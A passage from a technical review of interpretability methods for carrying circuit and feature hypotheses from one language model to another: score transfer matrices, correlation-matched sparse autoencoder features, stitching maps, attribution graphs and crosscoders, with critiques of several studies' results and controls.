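   L = D(P_clean ‖ P_intervened) + λ · (1 / n) Σ m_j

D is the KL divergence between the target model's normal predictions and its predictions under the mixture, n is the number of target components, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, the best solution would be to keep every component clean.

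6. Adjust W by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat over many prompts.

Once W is trained, a new task needs only the source scores. The researcher multiplies them by W, ranks the target components by the result, and tests the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on like any other circuit.

### A toy example

Suppose the source model has two components with scores of 2 and 1, the target model has three components, and W is currently:

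| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A (score 2) | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Source B (score 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The projected score of target 1 is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Targets 2 and 3 have scores of −2 and 0. The mask values are then 0.95, 0.12 and 0.50. If each target component has an activation of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the mixed activations are 3.8, 0.5 and 2.0.

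Say the target model normally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the mixture changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The KL divergence is about 0.116. The average mask value is 0.52, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.116 + 0.052 = 0.168. Training then changes W to reduce this loss.

On another task, the source scores might be 0.5 and 2. The same W gives projected scores of 2.5, 1.25 and −1.75, so target 2 now ranks above target 3.

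Many different matrices W give the same prediction, so W does not necessarily show which source components correspond to which target components. On the first task, a W with (1.5, −1, 0) in the first row and zeros in the second also gives scores of 3, −2 and 0, while ignoring source B. For any single set of source scores that are not all zero, every target ranking has a W that produces it. Training W on one task is therefore close to learning a mask directly on the target model.

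Training on several tasks limits W more. Under plain gradient descent from a W near zero, the prediction for a new task works out as:

ŝ_L ≈ Σ (s_new · s_t) u_t, summed over the training tasks t

Here s_t holds the source scores for task t, and u_t holds the target scores that training on t has built up. So the prediction is a blend of the target circuits for the training tasks, weighted by how similar each task's source scores are to the new task's. This can work well even if no source component has a counterpart in the target model.

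### Results from Llama 3 1B to 3B

Shao and colleagues used the six tasks of the MIB benchmark: IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, addition, subtraction, and easy and hard science questions. They trained W on the same task as the test, on a related task (addition for subtraction, easy science for hard science, or vice versa), or on all five other tasks. The table gives the CPR, the score for faithfulness across circuit sizes.

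| | IOI | Colours | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random W | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direct attribution in the 3B model | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| DFA, same task | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| DFA, related task | – | – | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
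| DFA, all other tasks | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Training on all other tasks did about as well as training on a related one. The average for related tasks covers only four columns, where training on all other tasks averages 0.46. Shao and colleagues call this setting zero-shot, but for four of the six tasks the training data includes the related task. When they tested addition, for example, 17,400 of the 30,880 training prompts were subtraction problems. The colour questions have no related task but share their multiple-choice format with the science questions. IOI is the only task with no similar task in the training data, and it scored 0.31.

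Because the CPR depends mainly on large circuits, a score near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that DFA found a small circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, propose a measure that gives small circuits more weight.

The scores also depend on how the researchers scored the source components. For addition, with W trained on all other tasks, the three variants gave 0.28, 0.51 and 0.82. The tables give no range over repeated training runs, and the colour task has only 50 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

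### The controls

Shao and colleagues compared DFA with four controls. The first is a random, untrained W. The second scrambles the source scores before multiplying them by a trained W, and the third shuffles the columns of the trained W. The fourth uses no training and maps each source layer to the two target layers nearest in relative depth.

| Llama 3 1B to 3B | IOI | Colours | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science |
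|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random W | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scrambled source scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled columns | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Depth heuristic | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DFA, all other tasks | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The depth heuristic fails, so knowing roughly how deep the important source components lie is not enough to predict the target circuit. Shuffling the columns is a weaker test than it seems, because it assigns the target scores to the wrong components, which would ruin any mask, including one learned without a source model.

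Scrambling the source scores is the most relevant control, and it supports DFA for this pair of models. The results for other pairs are mixed. With W trained on all other tasks, scrambled scores beat the correct ones in 6 of 54 comparisons for Llama and 17 of 45 for Qwen, across the three scoring variants and all tasks. On the colour questions, scrambled scores won all nine Qwen comparisons, once by 0.60 to 0.34. Shao and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that DFA outperforms simple baselines in all cases.

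The study lacks a control that uses no source model. A researcher could train a single mask on the target model with the five other tasks and apply it to the sixth. This mask might do well, because Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks in one model share many components. Scrambling doesn't test this, because it changes the weights in the blend and can reverse their sign, so it may distort a mask that would have worked without any source information.

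### Does DFA beat direct attribution?

Shao and colleagues report that predicted circuits sometimes score higher than the circuits that direct attribution finds in the target model. The 3B model's scores fit this, but the largest gains are on IOI, addition and subtraction, where direct attribution scored 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25. A random ranking scores 0.25, so direct attribution had found almost nothing on those tasks. On the other three tasks, where it did find something, DFA trained on all other tasks scored 0.01 higher on the colour questions and 0.05 and 0.10 lower on the two science tasks.

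DFA therefore beat a method that had failed, which could still be useful but doesn't show that the predicted circuit is better than what a good search of the target model would find. Stronger searches exist. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues measured a CMD (distance from the model's behaviour) of 0.19 for component circuits found with integrated gradients and 0.01 for edge circuits. Arora and colleagues' own method needs no source model. It learns a score for each target component, using mixtures of clean and corrupted activations much as DFA does, and it outperformed every baseline they tested on the benchmark, including integrated gradients. Shao and colleagues didn't compare DFA with either of these searches.

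They suggest that attribution gives cleaner results in small models, so a small source could supply a better signal than the target itself. Their own averages point the other way. Direct attribution scored 0.31 in the 1B model, 0.38 in the 3B model and 0.73 in the 8B model. (The table for the 1B model gives the method a different label, so that figure may not be strictly comparable.)

They also trained a version of W to reproduce the target model's direct attribution scores. It averaged only 0.31 to 0.33, which is unsurprising because those scores were nearly worthless on half the tasks. Replacing W with a small neural network, which is a more flexible map, raised the average to 0.50 for the same task and 0.54 for related tasks, but lowered it to 0.32 when the training data came from all other tasks.

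### Larger gaps, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-2

The next table gives scores averaged over tasks, where W for each task was trained on all the others. The last column is the predicted score divided by the direct score, after subtracting the random score of 0.25 from each.

| Source and target | Components | Direct attribution | DFA | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B to 3B | 528 to 700 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 146% |
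| Llama 3 1B to 8B | 528 to 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 44% |
| Llama 3 3B to 8B | 700 to 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 360 to 364 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 3B | 360 to 612 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 3B | 364 to 612 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 10% |

(The Qwen averages leave out addition.)

Shao and colleagues divide the raw scores instead, which makes weak results look better. On the colour questions, their recovery ratio for Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B is 27.8%, from scores of 0.30 and 1.07. Subtracting the random score from both scores first reduces the ratio to 6%. On IOI, one of the other scoring variants gives 100.2% recovery for Qwen 0.5B to 3B, even though the predicted and direct circuits both scored 0.25 and so recovered nothing.

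Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap between models grows. For Llama, however, predictions from the 1B model scored about the same in the 3B and 8B models (0.44 and 0.46). The recovery ratio fell because direct attribution worked much better in the 8B model. The size of the gap doesn't explain the Qwen results either, since the 0.5B and 1.5B models have almost the same number of components. The researchers suggest that attribution may be noisier in Qwen, but direct attribution with the same scoring variant did very well there, so the cause remains unknown.

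The GPT-2 results are the most relevant to the IOI hypothesis. In GPT-2 medium, direct attribution scored 1.42 on IOI, while DFA from GPT-2 small scored 0.22 when trained on IOI itself and 0.25 when trained on the other five tasks. The 0.25 is easy to explain, because GPT-2 small answers at most 10% of the prompts correctly on each of those five tasks, according to Mueller and colleagues. It is harder to explain the 0.22, since some W would have reproduced direct attribution's ranking exactly and training didn't find it. Merullo and colleagues had also already found the main chain of IOI roles in GPT-2 medium, so a low DFA score is poor evidence that two models use different circuits.

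### Using a predicted circuit in a port

Shao and colleagues tested only pairs in which both models belong to the same family. The formulas don't require this, because each model runs on its own tokens and W connects only two lists of scores. A researcher could therefore train a W from Llama to Qwen, but until someone does, DFA offers no evidence about ports between families.

Even a successful prediction would not independently confirm the source hypothesis. The loss in step 5 comes from the target model, so researchers train W on interventions in the same model whose circuit it predicts. Training also takes many runs of the target model, and each new pair of models needs a new W. The method saves compute only if the researcher reuses W for many tasks, and it saves little because attribution patching already takes little compute. Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning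 Learn Circuits?*, try to spread the training compute over more cases by training one graph neural network, a network that operates on graphs, on several pairs of models and tasks.

A high predicted score for a head in the 3B model also doesn't show which other heads it affects, or whether it moves names, detects repeats or does something that every task needs. The ranking can serve as a shortlist of heads to test for signatures, effects and connections.

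## How are sparse features from one model located in another?

Some circuit hypotheses concern sparse features rather than heads or MLP blocks. An example is the claim that a model has a feature that is active on plural subjects and raises the logit of "are". To port this claim, a researcher first has to find the corresponding feature in the target model, if there is one. Feature numbers are as arbitrary as head numbers. Wilam compared neurons partly because two separately trained feature dictionaries have no built-in correspondence.

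Researchers can establish a correspondence in two ways. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and pair features that are active on the same text. Or they can learn a map from one model's residual stream to the other's and carry the features across. (Training one dictionary on both models at once avoids the pairing step.)

### Pairing features by correlation

The researcher runs both models on the same N tokens and records every feature's activation at every token. The correlation between feature i in the source model and feature j in the target model is:

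r(i, j) = (1 / N) · Σ (a_i(t) − mean of a_i) · (b_j(t) − mean of b_j) / (σ_i · σ_j), summed over tokens t

Here a_i(t) and b_j(t) are the activations of features i and j at token t, and σ_i and σ_j are their standard deviations. The best partner for feature i is the feature j with the highest correlation. Token t must be the same in both models, so the formula works directly only when they share a tokenizer.

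*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) uses this method to compare Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. (This is not the Wang of the IOI study.) Mamba has no attention heads. Instead, each layer carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. The two models share a tokenizer and a training corpus, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of architecture.

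The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models. They then used 1 million tokens of web text to search all of Mamba's layers for the feature that best matched each Pythia feature. Two further comparisons within Pythia provide a baseline.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
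| Pythia and a second Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAE alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Changing the model's seed lowers it to 0.76, and changing the architecture lowers it only slightly further, to 0.74. The gap between 0.76 and 0.74 may be slightly too small, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search had twice as many candidates and was more likely to find a high correlation by chance. Repeating the experiment with RWKV, another model without standard attention, gave slightly lower correlations. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity.

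More than 30% of Pythia features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95. Wang, Ge and colleagues inspected the pairs and found that those with correlations near 1 were mostly features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features for broader concepts mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. A strict cut-off of 0.9 would therefore keep single-token features but reject many of the features that a circuit hypothesis is likely to involve.

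The researchers correct for this by subtracting each feature's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. For 90% of features, the difference was between −0.22 and 0.14. Someone porting a circuit hypothesis can make the same correction if there is a second version of the source model trained from a different random seed. A feature whose best correlation in the target model is 0.5 is a good match if its best correlation in that second model is also only 0.5.

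### Do matched features have the same relations?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether paired features are also arranged in a similar way. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation. After pairing features by correlation, the researchers compared these vectors with two measures that don't depend on how each model's coordinates are rotated:

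- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distance between every two features within each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. If the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close together in the other.
- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's decoder vectors to their main directions. It then finds the directions along which the paired features line up best and averages the correlations.

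Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Shuffling the feature pairs reduced these scores to 0.009 and 0.0004. Middle layers were the most similar in every pair of models compared across all layers, while the first layer never matched significantly. The lower RSA scores mean that the two models share broad directions more than they share the distances between individual features.

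These scores describe only the features that matched best. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of pairs after filtering, and only 7% when comparing Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, where SVCCA was 0.3. Shuffled pairs are also a weak baseline, since beating them shows only that the pairing is better than random. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70M model from different seeds had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers, so the Llama score could arise even between identical models. However, the Pythia SAEs had much less training than published ones, which probably lowered their similarity.

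A better control used SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. These SAEs had very little in common with those from the trained model, and the filters kept only about 1% of pairs. So the similarity between trained models seems to reflect something the models learned, not just the statistics of the text.

### How false pairs arise

Every source feature has a best match in the target model, even if nothing there corresponds to it. Frequent tokens are one cause of false pairs. Lan and colleagues give the example of two features, one active on the "!" in "I am BOB!" and the other on the "!" in "that cat ate!". The first may concern names and the second food, but both activate most strongly on exclamation marks. In a one-layer model trained on the TinyStories dataset, removing pairs that were most active on full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score between two SAEs from 0.73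 to 0.94. Removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect.

Rare features can also be matched by chance. The main experiments in that paper used 22,500 to 30,000 tokens for most models, so the match for a feature active on one token in 10,000 would depend on about three tokens. If two features, one in each model, are each active only once and on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever they represent. A port should use enough text for each feature to be active many times, and then check each matched pair on new text.

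Several source features can also have the same best partner. Suppose the source model has a separate feature for each weekday, and the target has one feature for all five. If each day is equally common and every activation has the same strength, each source feature has a correlation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with the target feature. If each feature is allowed only one partner, at most one of these pairs can be kept. Lan and colleagues removed many-to-one pairs, which raised one SVCCA score between two Pythia models from 0.03 to 0.35 but made little difference in most layers.

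Discarding such pairs during a port can hide a real correspondence. In the weekday example, the sum of the five source features has a correlation of 1 with the target feature, so the target model represents the same information more coarsely. Researchers should test such sums before concluding that a feature is missing.

### Learning a map between residual streams

The second method looks for a correspondence between whole activation vectors. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) in each direction between a small model and a larger one:

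T↑(x) = xP↑ + c↑ and T↓(y) = yP↓ + c↓

Here x is the small model's activation at a chosen layer, and y is the large model's activation for the same token. The researchers picked the large model's layer by its SVCCA with the small model's layer. They then trained both maps together on web text with the loss:

L = ‖T↑(x) − y‖² + ‖T↓(y) − x‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(x)) − x‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(y)) − y‖²

Each term is a mean squared error. The first two train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two penalise information lost when an activation is mapped to the other model and back, with a weight α that the researchers set to 1.

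Stitching tests a map by running text through the first layers of one model, mapping the activations, and passing them through the remaining layers of a second model. The table gives the average next-token loss after stitching, and the percentages compare it with the second model's normal loss.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
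| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

A rise from 2.77 to 3.08 means the model gives the right token a probability about 1.4 times lower on geometric average. For Gemma, the rise from 2.36 to 3.28 makes it about 2.5 times lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the limits of the smaller model. This explanation fits GPT-2, where the stitched model does about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but not Gemma or Pythia, where stitching the small model into the large one does worse than either model alone. There, the map itself must be losing or distorting information.

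### Transferring a whole dictionary

An SAE computes its features as f = σ(xW_e + b_e), where σ is its activation function, and reconstructs the activation as fW_d + b_d. To use a small model's SAE on the large model, Chen and colleagues map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a new SAE with the weights:

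- W_e′ = P↓W_e
- b_e′ = c↓W_e + b_e
- W_d′ = W_dP↑
- b_d′ = b_dP↑ + c↑

Each feature keeps its number, so the researcher doesn't have to pair features across the two models. But every source feature therefore gets a counterpart, including features that the large model never uses.

The transferred dictionary can represent only part of the large model's activations, because residual stream vectors have 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B and only 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. Mapping down to the smaller model sends some different activations to the same point, and the dictionary can't distinguish them. After mapping back up, every reconstruction lies in a subspace with at most 2,304 dimensions. The reconstructions therefore miss at least 1,280 dimensions of the large model's activations, and a feature that lies entirely within those dimensions can't appear in the transferred dictionary.

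The next table compares each original SAE on its small model with the transferred version on the large model. Added loss is the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Small and large model | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
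| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The subspace is only part of the explanation. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations down and back up without an SAE in between raised the loss by only 0.04, even though they passed through the same smaller space. The SAE alone adds 0.08 on GPT-2 small, but the mapping and the SAE together add 0.96. The mapped activations probably contain information in directions that the small model's SAE never learned to reconstruct. In Gemma, the round trip adds 0.30 and the SAE adds 0.50, which together roughly account for the 0.85.

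Further training on the large model improves the transferred dictionary. For Pythia, training from the transferred weights took 30% to 50% less compute than training from random weights to explain about 90% of the variance. A researcher who trains the dictionary further for a port should check how far each feature's direction has moved, because a feature that has changed a lot may no longer correspond to the one in the hypothesis.

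### What carries over and what does not

The same maps can transfer a single direction, such as a probe that detects a property or a steering vector that changes the model's output. Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight yes-or-no classification datasets. A probe on the full residual stream was about as accurate after transfer as one trained on the larger model. Probes on a few transferred SAE features beat random features on most datasets, but did poorly on the code and language datasets until the researchers retrained them.

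Steering results varied widely between languages. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers computed the average difference between activations on text in that language and on English text. Adding this vector should make the model answer English prompts in the other language. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B did so on 163 prompts, first with a vector computed in the 9B model, then with one transferred from the 2B model.

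| Language | Vector from the 9B model | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Languages that were more common in the web text used to train the maps tended to transfer better. This suggests that the maps learn little about directions that rarely vary in their training text, so that text should include examples that activate the features in question. The 9B model's own vectors hardly worked for French and failed for eight other languages, although the 2B model's own vectors worked in that model for all nine. The 9B baseline for those languages may contain an error.

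Steering the model to follow formatting instructions worked less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the maps were never trained on the chat template's special tokens.

In GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred more consistently than features for meaning, which mostly transferred either very well or very badly. A feature counted as structural if it stayed active when a sentence was rewritten with different content but the same form. For example, a feature for the last comma of a list would stay active, but a feature for food would not. A hypothesis about grammar may therefore be easier to port this way than one about a specific fact.

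All the model pairs in this study share a family and a tokenizer, so we can't use its results to predict how well a map from Llama to Qwen would work. Chen and colleagues list a test across families as future work. They also cite *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) among studies that use linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes.

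*PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, also maps from a smaller model to its larger sibling. It reduces both models' activations on harmless prompts to their main components, then predicts the larger model's components from the smaller model's using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The mapped direction can lie only in the space of those components, so a direction along which activations hardly vary on harmless prompts could be lost, much as the rarer languages were in Gemma.

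### Matched features can belong to different computations

A high correlation shows that two features are active on the same tokens, but not what activates them or what later components do with them. Two models might both have a feature for plural subjects, but only one might use it to choose the verb.

Pythia and Mamba both have an induction circuit, which predicts B after A if "A B" occurred earlier. In transformers such as Pythia, the induction head gets this information from position B. Wang, Ge and colleagues used path patching to find the corresponding steps in Mamba. They found that layer 17 combines A and B but doesn't enter them into its state until the token after B. Patching the layer's input to the state at that later token lowered the logit of B by 9 to 17, while patching it at B had no effect. They noticed the same delay for names in the indirect object identification (IOI)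 task. The two models have many matching features and a similar algorithm, but a port that tested only position B would have missed the mechanism in Mamba.

A transferred feature can also acquire a new effect. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that makes a later head attend to the start token, effectively switching the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature did the same to one head, but it also had the opposite effect of switching attention on. The researchers could not explain this second effect.

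### Retesting a feature circuit

After locating the features, researchers still need to test the connections between them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that finds feature circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library uses transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoder features can be paired by correlation as usual, but the affine method would need two maps, because a transcoder reads from one place in the model and writes to another.

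The library builds an attribution graph for one prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The library holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, which makes these effects linear and lets it compute them exactly.

A comparison between two models could proceed as follows:

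1. Build graphs for the same task in both models, with the same type of transcoder and the same rule for pruning weak nodes and edges. Use the difference between two answers' logits as the output. The library's graphs cover one prompt each, so repeat this over many prompts.
2. Group features with the same role into what Hanna and colleagues call supernodes. One group might be all features that are active on plural subjects. Grouping matters because Li and Subramani found that few individual features recur from prompt to prompt.
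3. Compare the edges between groups as shares, since activations differ in scale between models. The share of edge u → v is its absolute weight divided by the total absolute weight of all edges into v.
4. Intervene on the matched groups. Set their features to zero, or to their values on a prompt with the opposite answer, and check whether the answer and the later features change as the hypothesis predicts. Do the same to random active features as a control.

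In an invented example, the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", and the next verb should be "are", not "is". The researcher finds a group of plural-subject features in both models.

| Measure | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on the answer from plural-subject features | 45% | 40% |
| Share from error nodes | 10% | 35% |
| Logit difference, intact model | 3.0 | 3.2 |
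| Logit difference with plural-subject features set to zero | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The features and their edges match, but removing the features does far less harm in the target model. Other components may compensate, or the transcoders may have missed a second route, as the large share from error nodes suggests. The researcher can report that the target model has the features and a similar direct edge, but not that it depends on them in the same way.

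Attribution graphs are a poor test of hypotheses about how features change where heads attend. The library holds attention patterns fixed, so its edges leave out these effects. For IOI, the graphs for both models could omit the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name-movers and still look alike. To retest that connection, the researcher would have to patch the path from the matched features to the name-movers' queries.

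## What does a crosscoder add when architectures and tokenizers differ?

Pairing features by correlation requires the same tokens in both models, and Chen and colleagues tested their stitching maps only within model families. A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by training one feature dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a note they describe as preliminary. Researchers then used it mainly to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken report the first use on models with different architectures in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

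### How a crosscoder works

1. Run models A and B on the same text, and save the residual stream at one layer of each. The vectors x^A and x^B can have different lengths, such as 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.
2. Multiply each vector by its own model's encoder matrix. This gives every feature two scores, one from each model. Average them.
3. Keep the highest averages and set the rest to zero. The result is a single sparse code f, shared by both models.
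4. Multiply f by each model's decoder matrix to reconstruct that model's activation. Feature i adds f_i · d_i^A to the reconstruction for A and f_i · d_i^B to the one for B.
5. Adjust both encoders and both decoders to reduce the joint error:

   L = ‖x^A − reconstruction of x^A‖² + ‖x^B − reconstruction of x^B‖²

Suppose a feature for plural subjects gets a score of 3.0 from Llama's encoder and 1.0 from Qwen's. The average is 2.0. If that is high enough to be kept in step 3, the feature adds 2.0 · d^A to Llama's reconstruction and 2.0 · d^B to Qwen's. Since d^A and d^B are the feature's directions in the two models, the researcher gets a candidate counterpart without a separate search.

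### Relative decoder norm

The lengths (norms) of the two decoder vectors indicate how much each model's reconstruction uses a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare them with the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d^A‖ / (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖)

| Length of d^A | Length of d^B | R | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 | Almost exclusive to B |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Almost exclusive to A |

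The comparison works only if both models' activations are on the same scale, so Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale them before training. Cut-offs also depend on the formula. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger length, add 1 and halve the result. For lengths of 4 and 1, this gives 0.875, while R is 0.80.

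Decoder norms also don't show which model activates a feature. *fmxcoders* studied crosscoders trained on several layers of one model and found that decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, although on average only one or two layers drove each feature's activation. If the same happens between two models, model A alone may activate a feature with R = 0.5, while B's decoder adds whatever tends to accompany that feature in B. A researcher can check by setting one model's encoder scores to zero and seeing whether the feature stays active.

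### Why training favours shared features

The code allows only a limited number of active features. A shared feature that removes 1 unit of error from each model reduces the joint loss by 2. A feature exclusive to one model has to remove 2 units of error from that model to reduce the loss by the same amount, so training tends to prioritize shared features.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has nowhere to list words without an equivalent, so it translates the French "dépaysement" as "disorientation". A crosscoder can similarly match a feature exclusive to one model with an imperfect counterpart in the other. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that the features it does identify as exclusive tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings.

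### Shared features that look exclusive

The opposite error also occurs. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One used an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss each active feature's activation times the sum of its two decoder norms. This penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces the weaker of the two decoder vectors to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.5 to the base model's. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the loss for reconstructing a true contribution s as c is (s − c)² + c, which is lowest at c = s − 0.5. The reconstructed contributions are then 0.5 and 0, and R rises from 0.67 to 1, although the base model still has the feature.

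In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with activation f and two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2f. Two exclusive features with one such vector each, both active at f on the same tokens, also incur 2f in total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

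To detect both problems, they take a chat-only feature's direction and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − h_base(x)‖², summed over texts x

They calculate β_chat in the same way and take the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction itself detects decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder labelled chat-only had at least one of these problems.

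The second crosscoder used BatchTopK, the rule in step 3 above, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of text and puts no direct penalty on decoder norms. It had very little of either problem. Under this rule, splitting a shared concept takes up two places in the code instead of one. But according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, ordinary SAEs trained on the chat model, or on the difference between the two models' activations, found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did.

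The difference method and the β test both assume that the two models use the same coordinates, so neither works unchanged between families. For Llama and Qwen, a researcher could instead estimate the direction by regressing Qwen's reconstruction error on the activation of a supposedly Llama-only feature, then compare the fit with one from shuffled activations. A clearly better fit would suggest that Qwen has related information that the crosscoder missed.

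### Aligning text under two tokenizers

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair they collected 100 million pairs of activations from middle layers, half from web text and half from chat logs. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 200 active at a time. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 GPUs, and training a crosscoder took another day on one.

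Prompts for patching need matching positions throughout, but a crosscoder needs only pairs of activations that follow the same text. The alignment procedure works through both token sequences:

1. Skip whitespace and special tokens.
2. Compare the text of the next token in each sequence. If it matches, keep both activations.
3. If it doesn't match, extend the sequence whose text is shorter by one token, and compare again.
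4. When the two stretches of text match, keep only the activation at the last token of each, then continue after them.

Llama 3 splits "1989" into "198" and "9". If Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen 2.5 does, the procedure runs as follows.

| Comparison | Llama's text | Qwen's text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 1 | Extend Qwen |
| 2 | 198 | 19 | Extend Qwen |
| 3 | 198 | 198 | Keep the activations at Llama's "198" and Qwen's "8" |
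| 4 | 9 | 9 | Keep both activations |

The last token is a sensible choice because by then both models have processed the same text. But the procedure drops Qwen's activations at "1" and the first "9", so the crosscoder never trains on them. Testing a hypothesis about how Qwen handles the first digit would require other data.

The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts in full for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for the other pair. Most failures involved chat text with emoji, curly quotation marks or other special characters. When the procedure fails on a text, it keeps the part already aligned and discards the rest. These figures measure text alignment and don't establish that the two activations contain the same information.

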